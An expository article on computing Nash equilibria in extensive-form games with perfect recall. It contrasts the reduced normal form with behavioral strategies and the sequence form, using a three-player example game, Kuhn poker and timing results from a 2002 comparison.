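# Computing equilibria of extensive-form games without the reduced normal form

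## Game trees, strategies and Nash equilibrium

An extensive-form game is a game described by a tree of moves. The tree records who moves when, which events depend on chance, what each player knows at each decision and what each player earns at the end. Economists and computer scientists use such trees to model poker, negotiation, auctions and other situations in which people act in turn while seeing only part of what has happened. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

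To compute an equilibrium, one can convert the game tree into its normal form, a table of the payoffs for every combination of the players' complete plans, and solve the table. The reduced normal form is a smaller table that merges a player's plans when they differ only at points ruled out by that player's own earlier moves. The alternative is to keep the tree and work with the probabilities of single moves. Both methods use the same definitions, most of which John Nash and Harold Kuhn introduced in the early 1950s.

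### Moves, chance and hidden information

The tree begins at a single point, the root, and branches at every move. Each point corresponds to one history, the list of actions that leads to it from the root. At a terminal history, the game ends and each player receives a numerical payoff. At every other history, either a player chooses one of the available actions or chance moves. Chance is a fictitious player with no payoffs, whose moves have fixed, known probabilities.

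*Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) introduces the subject with Kuhn poker, a three-card game that Kuhn published in 1950 and that has both chance moves and hidden information. A dealer gives each of two players one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. Player 1 then checks or bets a dollar, player 2 responds, and the betting ends after at most one more decision by player 1. If player 1 holds the queen, they do not know whether player 2 has the jack or the king. The histories for these two deals therefore form one information set, which is a group of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart.

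Player 1 must play the queen the same way at both points. The available actions must also match, because different legal moves would reveal the opponent's card. Farina counts twelve information sets in Kuhn poker, six for each player. If the dealer also showed player 1 the opponent's card, the moves and payoffs would stay the same, but each of player 1's information sets would split into single histories. A game has perfect information if every information set contains only one history, as in chess.

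Perfect recall is a much weaker condition, requiring only that every player remember everything they earlier knew and did. A poker player with perfect recall can still be wrong about the opponent's cards. Cao and Dang (2025) define the condition precisely in *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality*, using a record of experience. For a given player and history, the record lists, in order, the information sets the player has met and the actions the player took there. The game has perfect recall if all histories in the same information set give the player who moves there the same record. If two records differed, a player who remembered everything could use the difference to tell the histories apart, so those histories would not belong in one information set.

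Most of the theory assumes perfect recall. Farina warns that solving a game can be intractable without it. The link between the different kinds of strategy, described below, also depends on perfect recall.

### The example game

The first worked example in Cao and Dang is a small game that shows most of the difficulties of computing equilibria. It has three players and no chance moves. Player 1 starts by choosing A or B. After A, player 2 chooses L, which ends the game, or R. After R, player 1 chooses a, which ends the game, or b. Player 3 moves last, after either B or the sequence A, R, b, and chooses N or Y without knowing which occurred.

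Four numbers describe how the players behave:

- x is the probability that player 1 chooses A at the start.
- z is the probability that player 1 chooses b at the later decision.
- r is the probability that player 2 chooses R.
- y is the probability that player 3 chooses Y.

The game can end in six ways.

| Course of play | Probability | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Payoff to player 3 |
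|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, L | x(1 − r) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A, R, a | xr(1 − z) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, R, b, N | xrz(1 − y) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A, R, b, Y | xrzy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B, N | (1 − x)(1 − y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, Y | (1 − x)y | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Player 3 must choose between N and Y without knowing whether play came through b or player 1 opened with B. N is the better choice after b, where it earns player 3 a payoff of 5, and Y is the better choice after B, where it earns 3. Player 1 prefers Y in both cases. Player 2 can guarantee a payoff of 3 by choosing L, while R yields 4 only if player 1 then chooses b and player 3 chooses Y. At that later decision, player 1 gets 2 from a regardless of what player 3 does, while b gives player 1 4 if player 3 chooses Y and 0 if player 3 chooses N.

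The game has four information sets. Player 1 has two, one at the root and one after the history (A, R). Player 2 has one, after (A). Player 3 has one, which contains the histories (A, R, b) and (B) and is the only information set with more than one history. The definition allows these histories to have different lengths. The game has perfect recall because player 3 has not moved before in either history, so player 3's record of experience is empty in both.

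### Pure, mixed and behavioral strategies

A player's pure strategy specifies one action at each of that player's information sets. In the example game, player 1 has four pure strategies: Aa, Ab, Ba and Bb. Ba includes an action for the later decision even though player 1 never reaches it after opening with B. Players 2 and 3 have two pure strategies each.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Player 1 draws one of the four plans at random before the game and then follows it. A behavioral strategy gives a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, which von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, describes as local randomization. Player 1 randomizes at the root and, if play gets that far, again after A and R. The probabilities used at these two points are x and z, so together they are a behavioral strategy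 for player 1.

Kuhn showed in 1953 that mixed and behavioral strategies are equivalent under perfect recall. For every mixed strategy of a player, there is a behavioral strategy that gives every terminal history the same probability whatever the other players do, and vice versa. This holds even though a mixed strategy can correlate a player's choices, because a single draw fixes all of them, while a behavioral strategy randomizes each choice independently.

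*Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) gives a proof that also shows how to convert a mixed strategy into a behavioral one. The probability of reaching a terminal history is a product of one factor per player, so it is enough to match one player's factor and leave the others unchanged. Under a mixed strategy, that factor is the total weight of the plans that agree with the player's own moves on the way to the terminal history. With perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to any given information set. The behavioral probability of an action there is therefore the weight of the plans that contain both the sequence and the action, divided by the weight of the plans that contain the sequence. Multiplying these ratios along a path cancels each denominator against the previous numerator and leaves the mixed strategy's factor.

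Suppose that player 1 in the example game plays Aa with probability 0.1, Ab with 0.3, Ba with 0.4 and Bb with 0.2. The plans that begin with A have a total probability of 0.1 + 0.3, so x = 0.4. Only these two plans can lead to the later decision between a and b, and Ab makes up 0.3 of their 0.4, so z = 0.75. Adding the 0.2 for Bb to the 0.3 for Ab would wrongly give z = 0.5, because a player who follows Bb never reaches that decision.

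Multiplying the probabilities of independently chosen moves converts a behavior strategy back into a mixed strategy. With x = 0.4 and z = 0.75, Aa gets probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and Ab gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as before. Ba now gets 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and Bb gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The result differs from the original mixed strategy only in how it divides the 0.6 on B between Ba and Bb, which lead to identical play. If a mixed strategy puts no weight on A, the ratio for z is zero divided by zero, and any value of z will do. Sakos uses equal probabilities in that case.

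Without perfect recall the conversion can fail, and *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates this with a one-player tree. In a simple case, a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. A mixed strategy can put probability 1/2 on left both times and 1/2 on right both times, so that the two choices always agree. Two independent coins cannot do this, because if both matching outcomes have positive probability, each coin sometimes lands left and sometimes lands right, so the choices will sometimes disagree.

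Kuhn also proved that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral strategy, the game must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that well-known textbooks and even Kuhn's own later lecture notes omit this result. The more familiar converse is the part that matters for computing equilibria. With perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral strategy, so a search can stay within behavioral strategies without missing any outcome that mixed strategies could produce.

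### Expected payoffs and equilibrium

Write β for a behavioral strategy profile, that is, one behavioral strategy for each player. If a history h consists of the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_L, then the probability that play follows it is the product of the move probabilities along the way:

P(h | β) = β(a₁) × β(a₂) × … × β(a_L)

Each factor is the probability that the mover at that point gives to the action, and for a chance move it is the fixed probability from the rules. The probabilities in the table above are products of this kind. To get player i's expected payoff, one multiplies the payoff at each terminal history by the history's probability and adds up the results:

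uᵢ(β) = Σ uᵢ(h) P(h | β), with the sum running over all terminal histories h

In the example game this gives

u₁ = x(1 − r) + 2xr(1 − z) + 4xrzy + 3(1 − x)y

u₂ = 3x(1 − r) + 4xrzy

u₃ = 5xrz(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y

A profile β* is a Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies if, for every player i and every behavioral strategy βᵢ that the player could use instead,

uᵢ(β*) ≥ uᵢ(βᵢ, β*₋ᵢ)

where β*₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. In other words, each player's strategy is a best response, one that maximizes the player's payoff when the others' strategies are fixed. Cao and Dang, who trace this definition to Nash, call the requirement global rationality. The comparison covers every alternative strategy as a whole, including those that change a player's behavior at several information sets at once.

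Every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies. Sakos derives this from Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Kuhn's theorem, which converts that equilibrium into behavioral strategies with the same outcome probabilities. Without perfect recall, such an equilibrium may not exist.

The example game has infinitely many equilibria, and Cao and Dang sort them into three types.

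| Type | x | z | r | y | Expected payoffs (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens with B, player 3 answers Y | 0 | any | at most 2/3 | 1 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Player 1 opens with A, player 2 ends with L | 1 | any | 0 | at most 1/3 | 1, 3, 0 |
| Players 1, 2 and 3 all randomize | 24/49 | 1 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 9/4, 72/49, 75/49 |

No player can gain by deviating from these equilibria. Player 1 earns 3 by opening with B when player 3 answers Y. The best alternative is to choose A and then b, which earns 1 with probability 1 − r and 4 with probability r, for an expected payoff of 1 + 3r. This is no improvement as long as r is at most 2/3. Player 2 never moves and earns 0 either way, and player 3 would lose 3 by switching to N.

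When player 1 opens with A and player 2 ends the game with L, player 1 earns 1. Switching to B would earn 3y, which is no better if y is at most 1/3. Player 2 earns 3 from L and could get at most 4/3 from R. In both of these types, z can take any value, because play never reaches the decision between a and b.

In the remaining equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the two actions at their first or only move. Player 3 expects 5 × (24/49) × (5/8) = 75/49 from N and 3 × (25/49) = 75/49 from Y. Once player 1 has chosen A, player 2 expects 3 from L and 4 × 3/4 = 3 from R. Player 1 expects 3 × 3/4 = 9/4 from B, 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 3 = 9/4 from A followed by b, and 13/8 from A followed by a. Any behavioral strategy of player 1 earns a weighted average of these three values, so none earns more than 9/4.

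Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy in a game of this size, but finding one in a large tree is hard for three reasons. The table of pure strategies usually grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Working with move probabilities instead gives each player a nonconvex maximization problem. Dynamic programming, which would solve the tree backward from its ends, fails because the value of a decision can depend on earlier play.

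## The cost of converting a game tree to normal form

The normal form of a game is a table of payoffs for every combination of pure strategies. It represents a game played over time as one in which all players choose a complete plan at once. Nash equilibria in mixed strategies depend only on this table, and in 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm for solving two-player games in this form. Conversion to normal form was therefore the standard way to solve a game tree, although the table can be very large.

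### The two tables for the example game

In the example game, player 1 has four plans and players 2 and 3 have two each, so the normal form has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. Each cell gives the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Player 1's plan | L and N | L and Y | R and N | R and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Ab | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 |
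| Ba | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Bb | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |

The reduced normal form merges the identical rows for Ba and Bb into a single plan, B. Player 1 then has three plans (B, Aa and Ab), and the table has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. Aa and Ab stay separate even though they lead to the same result when player 2 chooses L, because the merger depends only on a player's own earlier moves. The tree has six endings, so the reduced table still repeats some of them. For example, the ending (A, L) fills four cells.

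### Why the number of plans grows exponentially

The number of a player's pure strategies is the product of the numbers of actions at that player's information sets. For example, a player with k information sets and two actions at each has 2ᵏ pure strategies. The number of information sets usually grows in proportion to the size of the tree, so the normal form grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

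How many plans the reduction removes depends on how the information sets are arranged. Two of a player's information sets are successive if the player must make a particular move at one to arrive at the other. They are parallel if the player has made the same moves on the way to both, so that only chance or the other players determine which one comes up. Successive sets add plans, while parallel sets multiply them. To count the plans, let σ be a sequence, the list of a player's own actions up to some point, and let n(σ) be the number of ways to complete a reduced plan from there. Then

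n(σ) = ∏ₕ Σ_c n(σc)

The product runs over the parallel information sets h that immediately follow σ, and the sum runs over the actions c at each of them. If no information set follows σ, then n(σ) = 1.

A two-player game in von Stengel's slides shows that the reduction removes plans but parallel decisions still multiply those that remain. Player 2 first chooses a, b, c or d, then chooses between p and q after a, or between s and t after c. This gives 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 reduced plans, compared with 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 full ones. Player 1 chooses between L and R and, only after R, between U and V, which makes three combinations. A parallel decision between C and D doubles these to six reduced plans, compared with eight full ones. The reduction shrinks the table from 8 × 16 = 128 cells to 6 × 6 = 36.

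The formula gives a less favorable result for Kuhn poker. For each card, player 1 can bet, check and later fold, or check and later call. The three cards lead to parallel information sets, so player 1 has 3³ = 27 reduced plans instead of 64. Player 2 moves only once per game, so all six of player 2's information sets are parallel and all 64 plans remain after reduction. With thirteen different cards and the same betting rules, the tree has 1,405 nodes. Player 1 has 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, reduced plans, and player 2 has 4¹³, or about 67 million.

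The clearest example is a tree in which player 2 picks one of k moves and player 1, after seeing it, answers left or right. The tree has 3k + 1 points and player 1 has 2ᵏ plans, and the reduction eliminates none of them. With k = 30, that is more than a billion plans for a tree of 91 points. This tree is easy to solve without the table, however, because each of player 1's choices between left and right is a subgame, a part of the tree that forms a separate game and can be solved first.

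To rule out that shortcut, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, studied a tree without subgames. Two players alternate, with two actions at every point, and each player knows all earlier moves except the opponent's latest one. Player 2's first decision is a single information set. Before each later decision, player 2 learns one more of player 1's moves, so two parallel information sets follow each of player 2's own actions. A plan therefore consists of one of two first actions and a separate continuation for each of the two sets behind it. If f(J) is the number of reduced plans for a player 2 who moves J times, then

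f(1) = 2 and f(J) = 2 × f(J − 1)²

The values are 2, 8, 128 and 32,768, and the general formula is 2^(2ᴶ − 1). Player 1 learns nothing about player 2 before their own second move, so they have 2^(2ᴵ⁻¹) reduced plans when they move I times.

For a tree with N points in which player 1 moves both first and last, the reduced normal form gives player 1 about 2^(√N/2) plans, far fewer than the full normal form. At depth nine, the tree has 1,023 points and player 1 has 171 information sets, and therefore 2¹⁷¹ full plans, which the reduction cuts to 65,536. But the number of reduced plans still grows faster than any fixed power of N, and it squares when the tree becomes four times as large.

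### Many mixed strategies for the same behavior

The table is also redundant. Suppose a player has two parallel decisions between left and right and goes left with probability 1/2 at each. One mixed strategy that produces this behavior puts 1/4 on each of the four plans, and another puts 1/2 on "always left" and 1/2 on "always right". They differ only in how they correlate the two decisions, which has no effect because no play of the game reaches both. With k parallel binary decisions, a mixed strategy has 2ᵏ − 1 free probabilities, while a behavioral strategy has only k. An algorithm that works on the table therefore searches a space in which most directions don't affect play.

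A single equilibrium of the table can also correspond to infinitely many equilibria in behavioral strategies, which Cao and Dang give as a reason for avoiding the table. In the example game, suppose player 1 plays B, player 2 chooses R with probability 1/2, and player 3 plays Y. This is one equilibrium of the reduced normal form, but in behavioral strategies it corresponds to a different equilibrium for every value of z, which the plan B leaves open. These equilibria all have the same outcome, but some values of z are more sensible than others, because b would earn player 1 more than a when player 3 plays Y.

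Repeated payoffs also make the table harder for algorithms to solve. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) defines a two-player table as degenerate if some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than plans it uses. Tables made from trees are often degenerate even when the payoffs at the ends of the tree are random numbers, because an early move by one player can make the other player's plans equivalent. An algorithm may then face a tie over its next step, so it needs a special rule to avoid repeating the same steps forever. Describing the game by sequences reduces the repetition but does not eliminate these ties.

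### The size and time comparison of 2002

Von Stengel and colleagues measured how much computation the table requires on the alternating tree described above. They compared the reduced normal form with the sequence form, a description of the game whose size is proportional to that of the tree, and used essentially the same algorithm for both. The payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 100. For most depths, they generated 100 games and solved each from 100 starting points, using a C program on a 400 MHz Pentium computer.

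| Depth | Points in the tree | Reduced plans, player 1 | Reduced plans, player 2 | Average seconds, reduced normal form | Average seconds, sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 31 | 4 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 63 | 16 | 8 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 127 | 16 | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 255 | 256 | 128 | 25.4 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 511 | 256 | 32,768 | too large to store | 49.8 |
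| 9 | 1,023 | 65,536 | 32,768 | too large to store | 464.3 |

The reduced normal form was faster for small trees. The algorithm moves toward an equilibrium in pivoting steps, each of which exchanges one variable for another in a system of linear equations. A step can replace a whole plan in the reduced normal form but changes only a single move in the sequence form, so at depth seven the reduced normal form needed about 20 steps and the sequence form about 192. But every step updates the entire system, which is much larger in the reduced normal form. At depth eight, it had 33,026 variables, compared with 388 in the sequence form. Even at depth seven, a step took more than a second in the reduced normal form and about 0.03 seconds in the sequence form.

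The experiment covers only one family of two-player games, with random payoffs and no chance moves. This family was chosen because many choices in it become irrelevant after a player's own earlier moves, which should favor the reduced normal form. Modern computers could store the table for depth eight, but they could not handle trees much deeper than that. The table has about 2.1 billion cells at depth nine. At depth ten, the tree has 2,047 points, but player 2 has 2³¹ plans and the table has about 140 trillion cells.

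In *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) started with a method defined on the reduced normal form, but its number of variables and equations grew exponentially, so they rebuilt it in sequence form. They attribute the growth that remains in the reduced normal form to parallel information sets.

### Computing with only a few plans

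In equilibrium, the support of a mixed strategy (the set of plans to which it gives positive probability) may contain only a few of the plans in a huge table. Von Stengel and colleagues found that most equilibria of their random games were in pure strategies or involved randomizing at very few information sets. An algorithm could therefore avoid writing out most of the table.

Wilson (1972), in *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form*, did this for the Lemke–Howson algorithm. In a typical step, that algorithm raises the probability of one of player 2's plans from zero and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It must stop when one of those others falls to zero, or when a plan that player 1 is not using becomes as good as the plans in use. Checking for the latter normally requires a row for every unused plan. Wilson's method instead finds the stopping point as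 follows:

1. Ignore player 1's unused plans and raise the probability until one of player 2's other probabilities reaches zero. This gives a trial mixed strategy for player 2.
2. Compute player 1's best response to the trial strategy directly from the tree, working backward from the ends.
3. If the best response earns no more than the plans in use, accept the step. Otherwise the step was too long, so add a condition for the newly found plan, compute a shorter step and return to 2.

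The method stores only the plans in use, each as a list of moves, and generates others as needed. Its best-response calculation requires perfect recall. The method saves memory but takes more time, since a single step may require many passes through the tree. Wilson's version also doesn't guarantee that the number of stored plans stays small.

Koller and Megiddo (1996), in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games*, proved that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one whose support is no larger than the game tree. A mixed strategy affects play only through the player's contribution to the probability of each ending. Each contribution is a sum of plan probabilities, so an equivalent strategy has to satisfy only about as many linear equations as the tree has endings. If a system of linear equations has a nonnegative solution, it has one with no more positive entries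 than there are equations.

For parallel decisions, the smaller strategy is easy to construct. Suppose a player wants to go left with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at three parallel information sets. Choosing independently at each set puts positive probability on all eight plans. The player can instead draw one random number between 0 and 1 and go left at each set where the number is below that set's probability. This uses only four plans: left at all three sets (probability 0.2), left at the second and third (0.3), left only at the third (0.4) and right everywhere (0.1). With thirty such sets, 31 plans are enough instead of a billion.

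Koller and Megiddo also showed how to construct a small mixed strategy from any behavioral strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Without perfect recall, finding a small strategy that produces given probabilities is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless every problem in NP has one. Their bound also led to the first exponential-time algorithm for finding all equilibria of any two-player game tree. If a player has 2ᵏ plans, there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ sets of plans that could be the support, but at most 2ᵏᵐ nonempty sets with no more than m plans, so an exhaustive search takes exponential rather than doubly exponential time.

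Wilson's method can use the same idea to keep its supports small, by tracking the probabilities of the endings and discarding unnecessary plans. Von Stengel and colleagues nevertheless judged the combination slow because each step still calls the best-response calculation many times. Pivoting methods can also need exponentially many steps in specially constructed games, even if each step stores little.

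The double oracle algorithm is a modern relative of Wilson's approach. It finds an equilibrium of a small table, expands the table with each player's best response to that equilibrium, and repeats until no new plan improves on the old ones. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that it can take exponentially long on game trees. Their proof for trees assumes that the algorithm breaks ties in the worst possible way, so it leaves open whether a good tie-breaking rule would help.

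Some table methods can take every plan into account without listing any. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022) does this for multiplicative weights, a learning rule that shifts probability toward plans that have done well. Each sequence gets a number, and a plan's weight is the product of the numbers of the sequences it contains. A recursion over the tree computes the sum of the weights of all plans. It has the same structure as the counting formula above, and it counts the reduced plans when every number is 1. This works because the weights are products of this kind, and the probabilities in a mixed strategy don't always have that form.

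### The case for the reduced normal form

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that the reduced normal form keeps everything that matters for a rational decision, because a player can choose a complete plan before the game begins, with a response to anything they might learn later. On this view, it should not matter whether the tree presents the player's choices one at a time or all at once. F. B. Thompson had shown in 1952 that two trees have the same reduced normal form exactly when a series of changes that are inessential in this sense can turn one tree into the other.

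In the example game, one such change lets player 1 choose among B, Aa and Ab at the start. After Aa or Ab, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which one player 1 picked. The reduced table has the same 12 cells, but an equilibrium condition that requires sensible choices at unreached points can give different answers for the two trees. In one equilibrium, player 1 plays B, player 2 would play L, and player 3 plays Y. In the original tree, player 2 should expect player 1 to choose b after R, since b earns 4 and a earns 2. Player 2 would then prefer R to L, and player 1 would do better by opening with A. In the changed tree, player 1 has no later decision, so player 2 can suppose that a departure from B was probably Aa. This makes L a sensible reply and preserves the equilibrium.

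Kohlberg and Mertens took this kind of disagreement as a reason to base such conditions on the reduced normal form. The opposing view is that the original tree contains the relevant fact that player 1 decides again after seeing R, and that player 2 can count on this. The argument is about which features of a game should determine its solution, and one can accept Kohlberg and Mertens's position without writing out the table. As von Stengel and colleagues point out, the reduced plans are the corner points of a region in the sequence form, and the number of variables and equations needed to describe that region is proportional to the size of the tree. An algorithm can therefore work with the same set of plans without listing them.

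## Why best responses in behavioral strategies are a nonconvex problem

In the normal form, a player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from their plans, so it is linear in the probabilities the player chooses. An algorithm can avoid the table of plans by working with behavioral strategies, but the expected payoff can then contain products of the player's own probabilities. These products make finding a best response a nonconvex problem, and the usual proof that an equilibrium exists does not apply directly.

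### Products of a player's own probabilities

In the example game, player 1 chooses x and z, the probabilities of A and b, and has the expected payoff

u₁ = x(1 − r) + 2xr(1 − z) + 4xrzy + 3(1 − x)y

This function is multilinear, which means it is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. When x and z both vary, the product xz makes it nonlinear.

Every game with perfect recall has payoffs that are multilinear in the behavioral probabilities. No path enters the same information set twice, because the player's record of experience would be longer at the second visit, and perfect recall requires that record to be the same at every node in an information set. Each behavioral probability therefore appears at most once in the product that gives a path's probability.

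The probabilities at two of a player's information sets multiply only when the sets are successive, meaning that some path goes through both. In Kuhn poker, player 2 acts only once per game, so their payoff is linear in all six of their probabilities together. Player 1 may check and later have to fold or call, so their payoff contains a product of two probabilities for each card. Von Stengel names this nonlinearity as the problem with behavioral strategies.

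### What "nonconvex" means

Suppose players 2 and 3 behave as in the equilibrium in which everyone randomizes, with r = 5/8 and y = 3/4. Player 1's payoff then simplifies to

u₁ = 9/4 − (5/8)x(1 − z)

A maximization problem is convex if its set of allowed choices is convex and its payoff is concave. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A payoff is concave if its value at every point on such a segment is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two ends. Player 1's choices (x, z) form a square, which is convex, but the payoff is not concave.

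Player 1's highest possible payoff is 9/4, achieved exactly when x(1 − z) = 0, so the best responses are the points with x = 0 or z = 1. These points form two edges of the square that meet at a corner, and this L-shaped set is not convex. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both best responses, but their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), earns only 9/4 − 5/32 = 67/32.

The loss arises because averaging the two behavioral strategies creates a combination of moves that neither uses. At (0, 0), player 1 opens with B, and at (1, 1), player 1 plays A and then b. At the midpoint, player 1 plays A and then a with probability 1/4, and this combination earns 5/8 less than the others. Averaging mixed strategies avoids this loss. A player who follows Ba half the time and Ab half the time still earns 9/4, and the equivalent behavioral strategy is (1/2, 1) rather than the midpoint (1/2, 1/2).

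The same thing happens in any game where a player's own probabilities multiply. If each information set has two actions, the payoff is linear in each probability separately, so the matrix of second derivatives has zeros on its diagonal and its eigenvalues add up to zero. Unless the whole matrix is zero, at least one eigenvalue is positive and the payoff curves upward in some direction. The payoff is therefore concave only if all the products cancel and leave a linear function.

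Multilinearity guarantees that some best response is a pure strategy. With all other probabilities fixed, the payoff is linear in the probabilities at one information set, so the player can switch to a single action there without lowering the payoff. Repeating this at every information set produces a pure strategy at least as good as the original. But the number of pure strategies usually grows exponentially with the size of the game, so knowing that a pure best response exists does not by itself provide a fast way to find one.

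### Why Kakutani's theorem does not apply directly

Many proofs that an equilibrium exists use a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. For any strategy profile β, let F(β) be the set of profiles in which every player uses a best response to β. A Nash equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set, so that β\* is in F(β\*). Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a profile under three conditions:

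- The set of all profiles is nonempty, convex, closed and bounded.
- F(β) is nonempty and convex for every β.
- F has a closed graph. If a sequence of profiles converges to β, and best responses to those profiles converge to γ, then γ is a best response to β.

Behavioral strategies meet all of these conditions except the convexity of F(β), which fails in the example game at r = 5/8 and y = 3/4.

A simple example shows why the theorem requires convexity. For each s in [0, 1], let F(s) be {1} if s < 1/2, {0} if s > 1/2, and {0, 1} if s = 1/2. F satisfies every condition except convexity, and it has no fixed point, since no s belongs to F(s). If F(1/2) also included all the numbers between 0 and 1, then 1/2 would be a fixed point.

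According to Cao and Dang, existence proofs have relied on the normal form because of this lack of convexity. In the normal form, each player's best responses form a convex set. The example game does have an equilibrium on the L-shaped set, at x = 24/49 and z = 1, but one cannot prove this by applying Kakutani's theorem to the behavioral strategies alone.

### A separate agent at each information set

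An obvious fix is to use the agent normal form, in which a separate agent with the player's payoffs acts at each of the player's information sets and treats all other agents' choices as fixed. Each agent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so each agent's best responses form a convex set and Kakutani's theorem applies. The example game has four agents, two of whom share player 1's payoffs, and Kuhn poker has twelve.

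Every Nash equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium among the agents, because a player who cannot gain by changing their whole strategy cannot gain by changing one part of it. The converse is false. Suppose player 1 plays B and plans a, player 2 would play R, and player 3 plays Y. Player 1's payoff from each combination of actions is as follows:

| Opening move | Later action a | Later action b |
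|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

Player 1 currently earns 3. Player 1's agent at the root would get only 2 by switching to A, because a would follow. The one at the later decision gains nothing by switching to b, because play never reaches that decision. Player 2 never gets to move either, and player 3 would lose 3 by choosing N. No agent can gain by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium of the agent normal form. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can earn 4 by switching to both A and b.

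More generally, if player 1 opens with B and player 3 answers Y, the agents are in equilibrium whenever r(1 + 2z) is at most 2. A Nash equilibrium requires 3r to be at most 2. The two conditions coincide if z = 1, but if z is 1/2 or less, the agents are in equilibrium for every value of r.

The loss from this lack of coordination has no upper limit. If the payoff of 4 to player 1 were a million, B and a would still be an equilibrium for player 1's two agents. Checking pairs of changes is not enough either. Suppose a single player must continue k times in a row to earn 1 and gets 0 for stopping at any point. A player who plans to stop everywhere gains only by changing all k decisions together.

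An algorithm that improves a strategy in small steps can get stuck in the same example. Against R and Y, player 1's payoff is 3 − x + 2xz. As long as z is below 1/2, lowering x raises the payoff, so a search that starts near (0, 0) moves to x = 0 and stops at a payoff of 3. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the payoff falls to 23/8 before rising to 4, so it is not concave. Cao and Dang's local test rejects the combination of B and a because it also tracks the best action at the unreached decision.

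### Myerson's two-step procedure

Cao and Dang describe the traditional remedy, which comes from a textbook by Roger Myerson. It keeps the agent normal form but adds a check:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the agent normal form.
2. Convert each player's behavioral strategy into a mixed strategy, and check whether the result is a Nash equilibrium of the normal form.

In the counterexample, the second step converts player 1's strategy into the plan Ba. The check against the other plans then fails, because Ab earns 4 and Ba earns only 3.

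With perfect recall, the second step does not have to bring back the exponential computation of the normal form, contrary to Cao and Dang's objection. Wilson's backward calculation finds a best response without listing the plans, and the candidate passes if no player can earn more by switching from their current strategy to a best response.

A harder problem is that the procedure does not specify where to look for another candidate after one fails. In the example game, the agent equilibria with B and Y fill a region of the square of possible values for z and r, and the profiles in about a quarter of that region fail the check. The agent normal form also turns a two-player game into one with many players, so methods designed for two players, such as the Lemke–Howson algorithm, no longer apply.

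### A poor choice of variables

With perfect recall, the nonconvexity comes from the choice of variables, and a different choice removes it. In the example, let q = xz be the probability that player 1 plays both A and b. The payoff against r = 5/8 and y = 3/4 is then 9/4 − (5/8)(x − q), which is linear in x and q. The best responses form the line segment x = q. The sequence form applies this substitution to the whole tree.

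The substitution depends on perfect recall. Player 1 can recover z as q/x because only A leads to the later decision. If player 1 instead made the later decision after either A or B and had forgotten the opening move, the same z would have to apply in both cases. The new variables q = xz and q′ = (1 − x)z would then have to satisfy the nonlinear condition q/x = q′/(1 − x).

### Hardness without perfect recall

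Koller and Megiddo (1992) studied two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They gave an algorithm that finds a player's best guaranteed payoff in time polynomial in the size of the game tree if the game has perfect recall. They also showed that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

Even a one-player game can be this hard. Take a logical formula with clauses such as "p or not q or s", each with three different variables. Chance picks a clause at random. The player then meets its variables one at a time and sets each to true or false, seeing only the name of the current variable and remembering nothing else. The player earns 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise.

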